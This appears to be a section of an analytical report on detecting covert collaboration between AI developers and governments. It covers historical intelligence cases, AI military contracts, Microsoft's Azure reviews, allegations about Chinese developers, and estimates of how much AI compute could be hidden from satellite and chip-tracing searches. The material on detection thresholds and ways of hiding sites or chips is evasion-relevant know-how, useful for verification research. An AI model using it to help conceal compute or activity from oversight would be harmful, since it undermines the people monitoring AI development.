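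The federal police faced several obstacles. A foundation in Liechtenstein hid the owners, so the commercial register would not have led the police to the CIA. Most of the staff knew nothing, and those who suspected something usually had no proof. To find the weakness in the machines, the police would have needed cryptographers about as good as the NSA's. They would also have needed to know which models to test, because Crypto AG sold sound machines to some countries. The money looked like the ordinary income of a profitable company.

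Another part of the Swiss state already knew some of what the police were trying to find out. The Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee reported in November 2020 that the country's foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind Crypto AG and that the company exported weak machines. The service later used this knowledge to read foreign messages itself. The committee found that government ministers did not learn of this until 2019. In 2000, the police could therefore have truthfully reported that they had found nothing, and a minister could have truthfully repeated this to parliament.

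When a country benefits from a collaboration, there is a considerable chance that its police cannot or will not look in the right place. An outsider who didn't account for this might have thought that police with the power to question witnesses had a 60% chance of finding a collaboration as large as this one. Another country's police might have had less access but fewer reasons to stop searching.

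### What settled each case

| Case | What investigators first reported | What settled the matter | Time it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | September 1992: no evidence that the declared list was incomplete | The president's admission, then uranium measurements and old plant records | Six months to the admission, 18 years to the broader conclusion |
| Iraq | March 2003: no stockpiles found, but destruction not proven | A search under military occupation, with captured papers and officials | About 18 months |
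| Syria | From 2014: gaps in the declaration | Sarin attacks after the declared stock had gone, then access once the government had fallen | More than 11 years, and unfinished |
| Crypto AG | Mid-1990s: no proof of rigging | Leaked internal histories by the CIA and the BND | About 25 years |

In each of these cases, the truth came out because someone who controlled the evidence confessed, lost power or leaked it, not because the original investigators searched harder with the access they had. The inspectors in South Africa did a great deal of skilled work, but they did the work on weapons only after De Klerk had disclosed the weapons programme. A search for a covert AI collaboration might have to wait for a similar opening, such as a new government, a bankruptcy or a disaffected official with a copy of the files.

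The inquiries also made opposite errors. The Swiss police failed to find a collaboration that existed, while American and British analysts believed in Iraqi stockpiles that did not exist. Someone who studied only one of these cases would learn to distrust either every clean result or every accusation. The Butler committee's point about overreaction applies here too, since the latest scandal usually influences investigators more than the frequency of such scandals does.

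### Why the cases give no base rate

We cannot estimate from these four cases what proportion of developers collaborate covertly with a state, though that base rate would be a natural prior probability for a search. A longer list would not help much, because a case is listed only if the truth came out.

Suppose that journalists, defectors and courts have exposed ten covert collaborations among 1,000 technology companies. If half of all collaborations come to light, there were 20, and the base rate is 2%. If only one in twenty comes to light, there were 200, and the base rate is 20%. The ten known cases fit both rates equally well. If a search with a 60% detection probability then finds nothing at one of these companies, the probability that it is collaborating falls to 0.8% in the first case and 9.1% in the second. An auditor who sets the prior by counting known cases is therefore guessing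 the rate of exposure, usually without saying so.

The list is also a poor guide to how often inquiries fail. The Crypto AG inquiry counts as a failure only because someone leaked the histories. Otherwise, the suspicions would look like a false alarm. Correct clean results are hard to confirm too. The inspectors in Iraq had theirs confirmed only because an army occupied the country and 1,000 or more people searched it. No one is likely to search an AI company that way.

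The times in the table are misleading for a similar reason. A collaboration that began in 2010 and will take forty years to surface cannot be in the data yet, so the known cases include too many that surfaced quickly. Exposing one case can also lead to the discovery of others. In November 2020, after reporters had learned what to look for, SRF reported that Omnisec, a Swiss competitor of Crypto AG, had also sold rigged machines.

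Ecologists estimate how many animals they have not seen by comparing two separate counts. Applied to covert collaborations, this method would give too low a total because two of its assumptions fail. If journalists had exposed ten collaborations and defectors eight, with four on both lists, the estimated total would be 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. Fourteen are known, so about six would still be hidden. This assumes that every collaboration is equally likely to appear on each list and that neither list influences the other. But a carefully hidden project is likely to be missing from both lists, and journalists talk to defectors.

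Estimating a base rate requires a group in which someone investigated every member, suspected or not. At least one past inquiry partly meets this condition. In 1975 a US Senate committee under Frank Church, with access to the agencies' files, found that all three main companies that carried telegrams between the United States and other countries had secretly given copies to the NSA or its predecessors, in some cases for thirty years. Frontier AI developers are also few and useful to intelligence agencies, so the telegram companies may be a better comparison than technology companies in general. But the finding covers one country in one period, and the committee examined these companies because they carried the traffic that the NSA wanted. Even if AI developers were comparable, three out of three would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as low as 37%.

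## Public records and company reviews of AI work for governments

The Senate committee that exposed the telegram companies could read the intelligence agencies' files, but outsiders investigating AI developers today must rely on procurement databases, records requests, leaks, the companies' own reviews and accusations by rival governments. Since the start of 2025, these sources have revealed a good deal about what developers do for the American and Israeli militaries. Nearly all of it concerned relationships already known to exist, so it is better evidence of how outsiders learn the purpose and extent of such work than of how they would discover a partnership nobody suspected.

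### The contracts The Intercept sued for

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, but published few of the terms. The Intercept requested the contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone the right to obtain federal agencies' records, with exemptions. It then sued, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

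Biddle reports that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of data. An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, lets the company place engineers inside the military, including at the combatant commands that direct operations. Readers of the announcements alone would have known about the contracts but probably not how closely the two sides would work. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how far the collaboration went.

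Officials also blacked out the February amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might have shown whether OpenAI can check what the military does with its models. The documents on Google's and xAI's contracts contain no such section. Those companies may have no oversight, or the terms may be in papers that the government has yet to hand over. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' contracts for classified networks.

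Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. OpenAI's spokesman said that its signed agreement contains the limits the company had announced, which also cover mass domestic surveillance and "high-stakes automated decisions". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* notes that OpenAI had published some of the contract's wording on surveillance, including a promise that the system "shall not be used for unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Monitoring under some constraint might therefore comply, and outsiders don't know what the parties would count as a constraint.

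Even a document that the government releases can mislead. One version of OpenAI's contract includes a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that rarely declines what the military asks of it. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed this in a draft and removed it when the company objected, and the Pentagon also denies agreeing to it. But *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had asked only for final contracts and that nothing in the files was marked as a draft. A page that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded contract with the same version number. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed one, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI.

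OpenAI's account is plausible, since agencies do send out the wrong files. The contract would settle the question, but only OpenAI and the Pentagon have it. They could release the relevant page. If the document was a draft, the public learned of the Pentagon's request only because of a clerical error. The request matters even if OpenAI refused it, since the Pentagon could ask another developer for the same thing.

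Records requests also have limits. The law covers federal agencies but not companies, and it exempts classified information and trade secrets. Requesters have to describe the records they want, which is difficult if they don't know about the project. A reporter learned that the Air Force Research Laboratory had paid more than $100,000 to a company that provides generative AI to the military, and asked what the work was for. The laboratory sent back many pages that were completely blacked out, according to 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages*.

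Agencies may also refuse to say whether records exist. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after a covert collaboration between the CIA and the businessman Howard Hughes's company. In 1974 the CIA used a ship called the Hughes Glomar Explorer to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine, while the company pretended that the ship was for mining the seabed. When the journalist Harriet Phillippi later asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. If an agency gives this response to every question about secret work, receiving one is not evidence for or against a covert collaboration.

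### The contract that hardly anyone noticed

US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, had a $3.5 million contract with OpenAI for "AI platform training". Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, found that this was OpenAI's largest payout from the federal government. The Pentagon had by then committed only $2 million under a separate OpenAI contract, which news reports valued at its $200 million maximum. Apart from machine-written text, the only discussion of the Cyber Command contract that Poulson found was a LinkedIn post by a procurement analysis company.

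The contract was listed in a federal database, where anyone with an account could have read the entry. But a public record reveals something only if someone reads it and understands why it matters, and the headline figure had drawn attention to a different contract.

The contract was active on 2 March 2026, when OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that OpenAI's services "will not be used by Department of War intelligence agencies like the NSA". (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The contract does not necessarily contradict the statement, because Cyber Command is formally a military command, not an intelligence agency, and the statement was about OpenAI's new agreement. But Cyber Command and the NSA share a base, and one officer has traditionally led both. Paul Nakasone held both posts before he joined OpenAI's board. Readers could easily have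 concluded from the statement that OpenAI was not working with either organisation.

OpenAI could have prevented this by listing its current contracts with the military's cyber and intelligence bodies, including any for training. Poulson asked the company what limits it placed on helping with wiretaps of foreigners, and whether it had guarded against a conflict of interest over Nakasone. OpenAI did not respond.

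Procurement data have also become harder to use. The Pentagon buys much of its AI through "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal purchasing rules and do not appear on USASpending.gov, the main public spending site. Poulson thinks this is partly why reporters missed the Cyber Command contract. An older database did list these agreements, but in February 2026 the government began redirecting its visitors to a site that requires a login and limits automated queries.

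Some entries are false. Ronald Lovelace, a security researcher, exploited a flaw to insert two invented $1 payments to OpenAI. He reported what he had done, but the entries stayed up. He warned that a malicious person would instead disguise a payment as one to a small church or tribal community. Poulson had earlier found an invented $1 billion payment from the software company Palantir to itself. An investigator therefore has to follow up any odd entry before treating it as evidence.

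Classified spending is a bigger gap. The United States spent about $106 billion on intelligence in the 2024 fiscal year and publishes little more than the totals. OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command would be about 0.003% of that spending. If an agency paid a developer from the secret part of the budget, even a careful reading of public records would not reveal the payment.

### What Google can see of its classified work

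On 28 April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's classified agreement, citing a single source. Reuters could not verify the story. A spokesperson for Google's public-sector business told The Information that the agreement amended an existing contract. Three days later the Pentagon included Google in an announcement of deals for classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026). The Pentagon evidently wanted the agreement known, so the speed of this confirmation is weak evidence of how soon a secret agreement would become public.

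The Greek news site Insider.gr relays two further terms from the report. Google has to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, and it has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions. The first term could lead to a modified model that outsiders never see, although the government may rarely ask for such changes.

Neither party has published how much Google can see of the model's use. It probably sees little, because classified networks are separate from the internet and a model running on one cannot send its logs back to the developer in the usual way. Google already sells a version of its cloud that works without any connection to the company. Google engineers with security clearances might see more while maintaining the system, but they could not share it with managers who lack clearances. Google's best clue may be the requests to adjust filters.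 If officers asked for a model that would discuss the effects of explosives on buildings, Google staff could probably infer the purpose.

Other developers seem to know just as little. After a US strike killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war with Iran, Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used his company's tools in the strike. According to Biddle, he said he did not know. If Google is in the same position, it can only give assurances about what its contract permits, and an investigator would have to ask the Pentagon how the tools were used.

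### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft could see more because the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's public cloud, which runs on the company's own servers. In February 2025 the Associated Press reported that the military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, according to Fortune. The AP also reported that Israel used Azure to transcribe, translate and process intelligence from mass surveillance, which officers could cross-check with Israeli targeting systems.

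In May 2025, after complaints from employees and the public, Microsoft (2025) published the findings of an internal review and an unnamed outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. They also found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft disclosed that it had given Israel limited emergency help to rescue hostages after the Hamas attack, approving some requests and refusing others.

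Microsoft said in its statement that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines or what the ministry does on other providers' cloud services. The statement was more candid than most of its kind, and a careful reader would have concluded that any abuse was probably happening outside Azure.

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the Israeli signals intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls a day on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population*, wrote that Yossi Sariel, then head of the unit, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in late 2021. They wrote that Nadella supported a plan to give the unit a separate area within Azure, where it stored the recordings. Microsoft says that Nadella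 was not told what kind of data the unit meant to store.

The reporters drew on leaked Microsoft documents and sources in Israeli intelligence. JFJFP's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* recounts their sources' claim that a dedicated team of Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, had worked directly with the unit. Hasnain's *'A million calls an hour'* quotes a passage saying that leaked files suggested engineers knew the data would include raw intelligence such as audio files. The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief* adds that the documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

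Nine days after The Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions and kept the rest of the relationship. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* reports that, according to The Guardian's sources, Microsoft told Israeli officials the unit had violated its terms of service, which means the May finding about those terms was wrong.

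The second review had no better access to data than the first. Microsoft said that it had never opened the customer's files and had searched its own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, all of which it could have searched in May. The difference was that The Guardian had named a unit, a type of data and a country, in allegations Microsoft described as "additional and precise". A review with a lead that specific is much more likely to find a problem than one that asks staff whether anything is wrong.

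The cost of the storage would not have stood out to an accountant looking for anomalies. At two cents per gigabyte a month, roughly the list price for ordinary cloud storage, 11,500 terabytes costs about $230,000 a month, or under $3 million a year. Microsoft's yearly revenue is around $280 billion, and the defence ministry was already a customer.

Microsoft's staff may have been a bigger obstacle. In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left the company, and several of his managers reportedly left too. Daily Sabah's *Microsoft Israel chief to step down over military surveillance ties* reports that Microsoft had been examining whether employees in Israel had fully informed its leaders about how the military used Azure. If they had not, interviewing the same people in 2025 would have been an unreliable way to learn about that use. No one has published findings on this, and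 the departures do not show that the staff concealed anything.

In June 2026 Microsoft said in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* that the investigation was complete and its factual findings had not changed. Microsoft promised stricter reviews before national security contracts, a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries, and an anonymous channel for concerns about how customers use its technology. The clearances matter because an employee who holds one from a foreign government may be legally unable to tell headquarters what that government is doing. A month earlier the American digital rights group EFF and four other organisations had asked the company to publish the investigation's findings, but it published only a short summary.

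The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) points out that nobody examined the contents of the stored data, and that the summary leaves out the departures in Israel. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that officers had used the stored calls to prepare air strikes, which would contradict the main finding of May 2025. A review of business records could hardly confirm or refute that claim. The evidence may also be gone, because the unit reportedly moved the data after the story appeared and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud.

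Whether this was covert collaboration depends on who counts as the developer. At Crypto AG, the owners knew the secret but most of the staff did not. At Microsoft, some engineers apparently knew the project's purpose, while the company's leaders say they did not. If so, the work was hidden from headquarters too, and senior executives could have honestly denied it to an investigator who questioned only them.

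### Allegations about Chinese developers

Most public claims that Chinese AI developers secretly help China's military come from American officials. In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting the country's military and intelligence operations. The official cited more than 150 mentions of DeepSeek in procurement records of the PLA and its suppliers, and said the support went beyond access to DeepSeek's published models. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters.

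The procurement records are weak evidence of collaboration because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many Chinese firms do this. The PLA can use such models without the company's help, so a tender for a system built on DeepSeek's model would look much the same whether or not DeepSeek had helped. A record that the company had won the tender or sent engineers would be far stronger evidence. The official's claim that DeepSeek did more than publish its models matters most, but no evidence for it was published.

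In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama model into a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta said it had not authorised this use. People did not generally take the report as a sign that Meta was working for the PLA, and mentions of DeepSeek in Chinese tenders deserve the same caution.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to Zhipu, another Chinese developer, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. American rules require officials to have "reasonable cause to believe" such a claim, based on specific facts, but do not require them to publish those facts. Tencent similarly called its inclusion on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies a mistake. Alibaba's dispute with the White House over an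 unpublished memo also ended with an accusation and a denial that outsiders could not check.

The phone maker Xiaomi got a court to examine the evidence against it after the Pentagon put it on an earlier version of its list in January 2021. The Pentagon's case depended largely on the company's investment in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder. A federal judge blocked the listing in March, and the government dropped it in May. The case shows that officials can make an accusation on very little evidence, but courts have since upheld other listings, so it does not show that the rest are baseless.

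The denials are weak evidence too. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with intelligence work and keep what they know of it secret, so a company that had helped might have to deny it. It would also have a commercial motive to deny it because, as Chan notes, the United States restricts the flow of its technology to companies with links to the PLA. But an innocent company would have the same commercial motive and would probably deny the accusation in similar words.

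Chinese sources can be useful when they are specific. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published for 2023 and 2024, and found many young private companies among the winners. These companies were working for the military openly, so the study provides little evidence about secret work, which probably would not appear in published award notices.

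American officials may well have better evidence they can't release without exposing a source. Before the invasion of Iraq, officials also cited evidence they could not show the public. The published record on DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba is consistent with secret collaboration, but also with the military simply buying or downloading the companies' products.

### How likely each source was to reveal a hidden collaboration

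The table gives rough estimates of the chance that each source would reveal a collaboration within about five years of its start. These are judgements based mainly on the cases above, and they vary greatly with how hard the parties try to hide the work.

| Source | A contract that nobody announced | Hidden purpose or extent of known work | A partnership that both parties hide completely |
|---|---|---|---|
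| Procurement data | Likely, if someone reads the entries | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Records requests | Likely, if someone knows to ask and can sue | About even for the terms, unlikely for the actual use | Very unlikely |
| Leaks | Unlikely for a small contract | About even | Unlikely |
| Company reviews | Likely | Unlikely without a precise allegation, likely with one | Very unlikely if senior managers are involved |
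| Official allegations by a rival state | Likely, though false alarms are common | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The first column assumes an unclassified contract that appears in a public database, as the Cyber Command contract did. Even that contract went unnoticed for some time, and a classified one would belong in the last column. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, writes that the US military's use of AI has been subject to "minimal transparency", which is a reason to lower most of the estimates for the United States.

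Leaks are the best of these sources for detecting a completely hidden partnership, but their likelihood depends on how many people know about the work and how they feel about it. Suppose that 50 people know of a project for four years. If each has a 1% chance per year of telling a reporter, the chance of at least one leak is 87%. If each has a 0.1% chance, it is 18%. Nobody knows the right figure for AI developers. Many Microsoft employees objected to the company's work for Israel, which probably made leaks more likely. A small team of volunteers with security clearances would be much less likely to leak.

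A rival state's intelligence service can intercept messages and recruit informers, so it may be more likely to discover a secret partnership than the table suggests. But it will often keep the discovery to itself to protect its methods, as the Swiss service did with Crypto AG. The public therefore can't infer much from the lack of an accusation, and an accusation is weak evidence unless the accuser publishes something that would look different if the company were innocent.

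If "very unlikely" and "unlikely" in the last column both mean about 10%, and the five sources are independent, the chance that at least one of them reveals a completely hidden partnership is 41%. If none of them reveals anything, a suspicion of 20% falls to 12.9%. The actual drop is smaller because the sources depend on each other. The Intercept could sue for the contracts because the Pentagon had announced them, and Microsoft began its second review because of The Guardian's story, which relied on leaked documents. If a partnership begins with no announcement and no one leaks it, there will probably be nothing to prompt a records request or company review.

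These sources also work better in some countries than in others. American reporters can sue the Pentagon, and Microsoft's employees can protest and expect the company to answer them in public. A Chinese reporter or engineer who did the same would face much greater risks. Counts of exposed collaborations will therefore be skewed toward more open countries, and people may wrongly conclude from them that developers elsewhere do less for their governments.

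## Estimates of how much computing power could be hidden

Satellites can photograph data centres as easily in closed countries as in open ones, so searches for computing power depend less on how freely people can speak than leaks and lawsuits do. Several researchers have estimated how much of the world's AI hardware outsiders can find and how much a government might hide. Most had a future AI treaty or existing export controls in mind, not a developer's secret work for a state, so their estimates don't exactly measure what an investigator of covert collaboration would need to know.

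### Why large AI projects leave physical traces

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Analysts can therefore estimate how many AI chips exist in the world and compare that total with the chips they have found, but nobody has a similar total for secret contracts.

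A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts of electricity, day and night. That would serve about 10,000 American homes, based on the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that one gigawatt would serve around a million. The site turns nearly all of this electricity into heat, which it has to release outdoors, usually through cooling towers or chillers (large refrigeration units).

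A 10-megawatt site would also cost about $380 million. This is based on figures in *Methodology*, which explains how the non-profit research institute Epoch AI surveys data centres, and which imply a cost of about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, including the buildings. A government could pay this from a secret budget, but construction workers, equipment suppliers and probably an electricity company would still know that the site existed.

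### Finding data centres from above

Epoch AI's researchers usually learn of a data centre from a company announcement, a news story, social media or someone else's database. They then look for it in satellite images, where cooling equipment, rows of generators and an electricity substation together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They also read any permits that local governments have published. Air quality permits are especially useful because backup diesel generators pollute, so an operator's application normally gives the number and size of its generators.

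Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at the institute, explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a useful clue to a data centre's power consumption, which is in turn a useful clue to its amount of computing. On one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. They got almost the same figure from the cooling-water flow listed in a permit. To infer the chips from the power, they usually have to assume that the owner installed whatever chips it had been buying a few months earlier.

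Where the researchers had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. This range probably makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because they had adjusted the model using the same comparisons. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook the type of cooling and got 1.5 gigawatts, which they recognised as unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover some standard Amazon buildings, which can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

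In November 2025, Epoch AI's survey covered 13 American sites, which held about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By August 2026 it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia, according to the institute's *AI Data Centers*. Epoch AI estimates that the survey included 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

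The other 54% is not necessarily hidden, because the researchers look for the largest sites first, mostly leave out those that opened before 2024, and expect to miss many below 100 megawatts. The 46% is also not the chance that the survey would find a secret site, because the researchers usually start from a public mention, which a secret site would be much less likely to have. They sometimes find sites by accident, as when they noticed Amazon and Microsoft data centres while looking for one of Meta's in Ohio, but nobody had tried to disguise those buildings.

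Researchers disagree about how much satellite images can contribute. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is hard to tell from images how many chips a building contains, what type they are, and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that images cannot show chips but defends their use for checking construction and making broad estimates of capacity. It compares companies' announcements with images of a data centre under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, and finds inconsistencies. An auditor could use images to check what a developer declares about its sites, but they would be much less useful for checking whether it has declared them all.

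### How small a site can be before searchers miss it

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how data centres of different sizes would differ from the buildings around them. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor but has industrial cooling equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

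Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that detection becomes much harder below this. Their main evidence for this threshold is a classifier, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university's computing cluster.

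Four small sites are a limited sample, since a program that recognised half of all such sites would miss all four about 6% of the time. The largest site that Clymer's program missed used 3.2 megawatts, and the sample had no sites between that and 10 megawatts, so the real detection limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

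A classifier can also mistake other buildings for data centres. If it did this for one in 1,000 buildings in a scan of five million, an analyst would have 5,000 false alarms to investigate. This is manageable for a government that can send people to look, but not for a small research group.

Electricity records could narrow the search for hidden data centres. A data centre uses about the same amount of power at night as during the day, unlike most offices and shops, but the same is true of refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Unlike satellite imagery, electricity records also require the electricity company's cooperation, which a state hiding a data centre could forbid.

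The 10-megawatt limit concerns heat, and newer chips do more computing for the same heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 running on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. A 10-megawatt site with the same mix of chips would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 in 2028. If satellite searches don't improve, the computing power they can miss at a single site will keep growing.

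All these figures describe sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government made a serious effort to hide a site, searchers could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They stress that this estimate is very uncertain, and there is no known case to check it against.

### Tracing chips to their owners

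Another approach is to start from sales and ask who bought the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, which traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78%) to named companies. (They call the units chips, but the figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since the total is close to other estimates in that unit.) Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are listed under China without a named owner, and 3.36 million under a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

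The bound is very loose in one respect, because a single project could reach it only by controlling every untraced chip. Most of those chips probably belong to universities, small cloud companies and other buyers who have never had a reason to publish what they own. A project that did collect a million chips and kept each site below 10,000 would need more than 100 sites, each with its own staff and suppliers.

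The figure may be too low in another respect, because a chip that analysts have traced to a buyer may no longer be with that buyer. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia had counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 are, and there may be an innocent explanation, but sales records would list a known owner for all 136,000.

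### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many reached China anyway, using two methods that should give roughly the same answer. One counts the chips that smugglers allegedly diverted from legitimate sales outside China, and the other estimates how many chips people were selling inside China.

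The first method was to list the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025. These add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine tenths of which comes from two cases, Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro. US prosecutors accuse some Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors state explicitly only that $510 million worth arrived.

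The total was then reduced, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and increased to allow for undetected smuggling. The increase was based on the assumption that between 10% and 80% of smuggling had come to light, with a median of 25%. There was no direct way to measure this proportion. It was chosen partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, whose detection rates were put at 25% and 33%. The result was a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

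Nearly all of that range comes from the assumed detection rate. A median of 530,000 chips with 25% detected implies that about 130,000 of the documented chips were counted as real. The total would be about 160,000 if 80% of smuggling had been detected, and 1.3 million if only 10% had. These figures are close to the ends of the reported range, so better evidence about the documented cases would hardly narrow it.

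The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sold, then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling. The Wall Street Journal had found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times had found almost 100 shops claiming to have the chips. The calculation used an assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The median estimate was 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

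Averaging the two methods, with more weight on the first, produced the published estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power and roughly what xAI had at the time. The combined range is narrower than either method's own range, which makes sense if their errors are independent. But both methods rely heavily on the same few newspapers and include some of the same cases, so their errors probably aren't entirely independent, and the true uncertainty is likely somewhat larger.

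Two earlier estimates are similar to Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The agreement between the three is weaker support than it looks, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS.

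Smuggling estimates show that hundreds of thousands of chips can probably cross a border against the wishes of the government that controls their export. They are weak evidence of how many chips are secret from everyone else. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and the dealers journalists interviewed were looking for customers. Most of the chips may well be doing ordinary commercial work that neither an American developer nor the Chinese government arranged.

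### Two judgements about a future treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards superintelligent AI as an extinction risk, has proposed an international agreement to stop anyone from building it. Governments would monitor existing chips and track new ones from the factory. One MIRI researcher guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says that nobody really knows. The researcher expects the number to fall over time, because hidden chips wear out and would be hard to replace.

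This guess isn't backed by a calculation, and it assumes that governments are frightened enough to accept intrusive inspections. It may be reasonable under that assumption, but it isn't an estimate of how many chips are hidden now.

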